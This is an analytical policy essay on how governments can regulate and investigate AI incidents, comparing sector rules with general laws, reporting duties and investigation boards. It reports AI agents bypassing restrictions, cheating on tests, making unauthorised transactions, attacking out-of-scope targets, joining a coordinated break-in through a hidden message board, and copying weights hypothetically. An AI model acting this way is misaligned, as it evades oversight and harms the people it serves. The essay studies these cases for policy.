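The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments are right to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Most high-risk fields already have strict rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that regulators applied such rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT.

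These regulators can often find out what happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, accepts the criticism that news reports seldom contain enough detail to explain a technical failure. The Uber crash in Tempe was an exception, because transport investigators had published enough about it for a later study to identify 24 sources of risk. Established industries are also better at collecting reports. Wei and Heim describe at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration, for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. They also cite an estimate that the agency's systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

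Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that harm depends on circumstances about which a model often lacks information. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter may catch the fraud. They would also put the main defences against misalignment outside the model. In the hospital, a pharmacist's signature would protect patients whether the false entry came from a misaligned model, a software bug or a tired nurse. A law that made the developer responsible for pharmacy procedures would fail, because the developer can't foresee how every hospital will use its model.

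They expect businesses to weed out badly misaligned systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

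Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) adds that restrictions on models burden companies that did not directly cause the harm. Such restrictions would also have to keep tightening as powerful models became cheaper to build. General rules can also be vague. The FRONTIER Act's definitions, for example, leave out "loss of control". Even a precise general rule can single out one danger, as the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 does.

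### How far this answers the problem

Sector regulators do have an advantage in expertise and legal power. The incident reports they collect also come from actual roads and hospital wards, where a model's ability to recognise a test matters less. But the investigators of the Tempe crash could learn so much partly because Uber had both developed the software and operated the car. A health inspector would have to go from the hospital to the records company and then to the model's developer, with less authority at each step.

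An OpenAI test offers some evidence on whether harm depends on how a model is used. The company ran its models on simulated office work designed to invite mistakes, with and without a policy that told the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. A bank regulator could require a policy like this without knowing anything about how the models were trained.

| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
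|---|---|---|
| All kinds, no approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, no policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths but its data leaks by only a little over a third. Overall, it prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes. Replacing Sol with Astra prevented about four fifths of them even without the policy, though the two models differ in more than their alignment training. Rules on use can therefore prevent many bad outcomes, especially where somebody can approve an action before it happens, but in these tests switching to a better model prevented more.

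Instructions can matter even more than this. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Vaid found that instructions can also increase cheating. When they added that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Whoever deploys an agent chooses such wording, so sector rules could cover it.

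The July break-in is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that businesses weed out bad systems early, because OpenAI had warning signs weeks earlier and still went ahead with its tests. Klonick could reply that this was ordinary carelessness, but the argument requires companies to notice warning signs and act on them, so carelessness undermines it as much as a deceptive model would. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looks better over a longer period, since OpenAI did tighten its controls and its next major model did better on most of its alignment tests.

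Developers, outside evaluators and academics have all observed models cheating on checks, so this problem isn't speculative, even if an AI catastrophe may be. A rule aimed at such cheating need not assume that AI could destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI develops. They object mainly to licences and other limits on who may build or release a model. They also concede that sector-based defences need many agencies to coordinate, which the US government has done badly.

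### Shared causes and different priorities

Part of this dispute is about facts, above all how many failures in different sectors have a common cause. Suppose a model causes equal harm in $n$ sectors, and retraining could prevent a share $s$ of it. A regulator who eliminates the problem in one sector prevents $1/n$ of the total, or 25 percent if there are four sectors. If every regulator acts and each prevents a share $r$, together they prevent $r$. With $s = 0.6$ and $r = 0.57$, roughly what the approval policy achieved for Sol, retraining and sector rules are about equally good. If their effects are independent, using both leaves

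$$(1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.57) \approx 0.17,$$

or 17 percent of the harm. If only one of the four regulators acts, retraining is more than twice as effective as the sector rule.

Nobody has measured $s$ for commercial products. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a research survey, treats cheating as a general problem of large models rather than a collection of separate bugs, which suggests that $s$ is high. Misalignment may also spread from one model to another. In an experiment described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect depends on the two models sharing the same or a closely matched base model, so it could link products that different companies built on one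 base model, but it gives no reason to expect related problems in the models of unrelated developers.

Other results suggest a lower value. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when questions resembled the training data, so a habit learned from code might be weaker on a hospital ward. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which removed most of the difference.

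Incident reports from every sector could settle much of this if they identified the underlying model. If one model fails in similar ways in hospitals, brokerages and car factories while its competitors don't, the cause is probably in the model. If different models fail in the same hospital, the hospital's procedures are the more likely cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and concentrated power matter more than catastrophic misalignment. Someone who fears loss of control may agree with them about every figure above and still care most about failures that nobody could reverse. The two views can also call for opposite policies. Releasing powerful models openly spreads access and helps defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it with some caution, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already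 downloaded.

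## What could keep the response to an incident general?

Lock-in should be weaker where general AI rules already exist. California and the European Union had such rules before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so the incident tested those rules.

### The laws already passed

Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report. Three are loss of control that injures someone, tampering with or stealing a model's weights if this leads to death or bodily injury, and any catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, deception that raises catastrophic risk, is the only one that can count before anyone has suffered harm.

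New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition as California's law. In June 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the Illinois bill as awaiting signature. A month later, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) treated it as enacted. Only California's law applied to the break-in, because New York's takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's was not yet in effect. A shared definition saves companies work, but any gap in it affects all three laws.

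In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies the number of days. Under the code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company.

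| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Internal models | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Only if it kills or injures someone |
| New York RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours | Yes | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | 72 hours | Yes | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Disputed | Only through the harm it causes |

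SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a law requires companies to report assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to assess less.

### What the laws did after the break-in

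At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena had applied that category to OpenAI's agents in July. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company, though it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide this. SB 53's exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably didn't apply. A materially higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest thing to show, since the damage was small. A company often has to investigate these points before it knows whether it must report, yet the report itself need contain little more than the date and a short summary.

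State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. This is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included one that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model acted without a user's request. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had risen.

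OpenAI opposed SB 1047, yet in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That is some evidence against lock-in, since a general law was already in place to amend. SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks may also turn out to be stronger than its incident rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI hasn't published the loss-of-control assessments it promised, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

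California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November Bonta sued, blaming the break-in on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). An attorney general can investigate, subpoena and sue without an incident report, but still has to learn of the incident somehow. In this case Hugging Face had caught the intruder and OpenAI had voluntarily explained what happened.

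The European rules came closer to working as intended. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

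Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is probably that the Act's duties apply to models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the Act would be harder to apply to an incident involving only an unreleased research model.

The Act also doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

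### Reports that don't wait for harm

Suppose an AI agent copies its own weights to a rented server, and engineers delete the copy an hour later. In California, since nobody was hurt, the company would have to report this only if the deception category applied. Under the European code, it would have five days to report it. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would probably have required a report too, because its definition of an incident doesn't depend on harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft leaves out deception, which the state laws include.

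A shared definition would remove these differences. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has offered one as a global benchmark, but it covers only incidents that caused actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from categories. Definitions create legal duties, so they cause friction when they differ, but researchers can categorize the same incident by cause and by type of harm without conflict.

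Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change what the government knows, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking ability, and failures of safety measures. They would keep these reports short and use narrow definitions only for heavier duties.

Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber accidents. Suppose a fault causes $r$ near misses for every injury, and companies report a share $p$ of them. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one report arrives before the first injury is

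$$\frac{rp}{1 + rp}.$$

If there are 30 near misses per injury, the chance that a near miss is reported before the first injury is 75 percent, even if companies report only one in ten. If the rule requires a report only after harm, that chance is zero. Someone still has to read the report and recognize what it means, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do in May.

Aviation investigators examine serious near misses, and an international rule bars them from assigning blame. Banks use near-miss data to manage risk. No binding AI rule requires near-miss reports. The main objection is the extra work they create, which is why NHTSA rejected them for self-driving cars. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later, and letting companies combine minor events into periodic, anonymous summaries.

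Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. AI relies mostly on independent databases, but eight of the nine fields have more than that. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people report less when they expect a fine. Wei and Heim therefore suggest a separate system for each purpose. For AI, engineers might report near misses confidentially to one body, while victims complain to another that can order audits.

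They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. Reports about pesticides, for example, come from farm workers, poison centres, doctors and laboratories, among others. AI developers' monitoring software can't replace such reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The review of nine industries is good evidence of what established reporting systems look like, but it doesn't measure how many accidents those systems prevented.

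Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government could start with a small reporting program and expand it, without a large new agency. But the proposal is about AI systems already in use, and the July break-in began before the system involved was in use.

### An investigation board for every sector

Officials can learn from reports that something happened, but finding out why takes investigators with access to the developer's records. After the break-in, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They learned that about 1,200 agents had found the hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to examining 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own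 response had worked.

The National Transportation Safety Board sets the scope of its own investigations. It already crosses sectors modestly, covering aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, so it can criticise the regulators. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies can cooperate somewhat more safely.

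An AI board set up this way could investigate both a hospital death and a trading loss, and would be well placed to notice if the same AI model was involved in both. It could borrow doctors or market specialists for each case, as the transport board borrows engineers from manufacturers. Because it would make no rules, it would have less reason than a hospital regulator to describe the cause as something hospital rules could fix.

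The precedent in computing is discouraging. The Biden administration set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, also modeled on the transport board, but it couldn't compel companies to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. An AI board would need a statute to protect it from a new president, and a legal right to the developer's logs and training records.

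### When to involve other countries

A national board might not see that similar failures are happening abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor goes through these questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military uses, remove it?
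3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a cause with recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
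7. Did it do permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a fault that others may share?

The rules can lead to escalating an incident, alerting other countries, or discarding it. Gomez and colleagues tried the rules on ten incidents from before May 2026. Five led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool and the sexualised images made with Grok. Two led to alerts. The three discarded included a military targeting system and a ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

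The rules worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well for harms that built up from many small cases. Each Grok image might rate a two or three for severity, and the rules caught the problem only by combining the images. The EU's financial sector already combines related computer failures this way. The same method could connect failures of one model that several regulators see separately.

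Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule would be useless if it escalated this every week or never escalated it at all. Gomez and colleagues propose acting on changes, as banks do when fraud losses rise above an agreed level. That requires companies to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't yet do.

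Gomez and colleagues also considered whether the affected sector should count, but left it out because it doesn't determine whether countries need to cooperate. That is the right choice for keeping a response general. Their test was small, though, and the same team wrote and applied the rules. In one case, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. They classified this as loss of control, but it led only to an alert, so even the rule for immediate escalation leaves room for judgement. The July break-in would probably have met that rule.

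No international body has the job of receiving such escalations, though the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The European rules may also need to change to handle cases with several causes. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that each incident involves one agent and happens once.

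### Drafting the bill first

Kingdon's model suggests that advocates of a general law should have a bill ready before the incident. The blogger gabsherm gives three American examples in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a short Treasury proposal from months earlier. The cyberattack-reporting law that Congress passed in 2022, after the SolarWinds hack, drew on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the hack became public. The Patriot Act, passed weeks after September 11, 2001, relied on existing surveillance proposals that had lacked support until then.

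To prepare for an incident, gabsherm recommends writing a proposal short enough to anchor a negotiation, building trust between its authors and congressional staff, and explaining the problem to people beforehand. After a hospital disaster, for example, journalists might ask which model was involved if somebody had already explained why that matters.

All three examples came from inside government, as gabsherm acknowledges, so they are weak evidence of what outside advocates can achieve. In all three, a law also passed. A prepared plan may also change once a crisis begins. The Treasury, for example, asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets, then used much of it to buy shares in banks.

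The Patriot Act is also the best example for critics of preparing a bill before an incident. Officials used the public's fear to get powers that they had failed to get in calmer times. Advocates of general AI rules could do the same, and so could a company that wants weak rules or an agency that wants to read more private messages. The advocates wouldn't prevent this by refusing to prepare, since the others will prepare anyway. Publishing the bill early would at least let opponents find its faults, and an expiry date would force a second vote, though with the drawbacks that Coffee identified. Lawmakers could also create the reporting duty and the investigation board first, then wait for the board's findings before adding restrictions.

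### Would a general body know enough?

A new AI body might lack a hospital regulator's knowledge of hospitals and, at first, might not know much about AI either. Bullock makes a similar criticism of the state laws. Illinois will require outside audits of large developers, but the developers will choose and pay the auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency with the power to license auditors and write rules could prevent this if it chose to use that power.

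The WannaCry attack of May 2017 suggests that a general body can gain authority quickly. The malware locked more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted over a third of England's hospital trusts. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes how the National Cyber Security Centre coordinated much of the response only months after opening. The centre's technical skill gave it credibility that a health agency would have lacked. Although the harm was in hospitals, the British reforms that followed also strengthened central cyber crisis planning.

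Central expertise has limits. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't arrived in time. Chatham House also concludes that the response to a narrow crisis in a field such as finance or healthcare may be easier to coordinate than the response to a broad one, because people there already trust the experts. An AI body would therefore work better alongside sector regulators than in place of them.

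### How preemption could freeze a general rule

A general law can also last too long. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) warns that the choices California makes now will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Regulating too early could entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to those risks.

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, would make early mistakes harder to correct. The Great American AI Act's three-year override covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. This was much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. But Bullock thinks courts would consider a state law's effect as well as its label. When California banned the sale of meat from certain mistreated pigs, the Supreme Court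 held that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow. A state rule on selling chatbots might fail for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train them.

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought enacting it as written would be worse than doing nothing, because it might lock in standards from 2026 while models kept improving. For incident response, the draft's block on new state laws matters more than its removal of existing ones. If a new kind of incident exposed a gap in 2027, states couldn't close it, and Congress has had much more trouble passing AI laws than the states have.

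The draft would have allowed some change. The Commerce Department could have written detailed rules, and from 2028 officials would have had to recommend updates to the draft's definitions every year. Its three-year limit also makes it easier to abandon than most statutes, unless Congress renews it. Still, preemption can block alternatives more firmly than a narrow sector rule does. A certificate for hospital software leaves a state free to regulate developers, but the draft's preemption clause would have forbidden that.

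Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced only the state rules it matched. SB 53, in the text CounselStack reproduces, offers another solution by letting California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's. Developers could then comply with both by following the federal rules, without reporting twice, and the state law would remain if a later administration weakened the federal rules.
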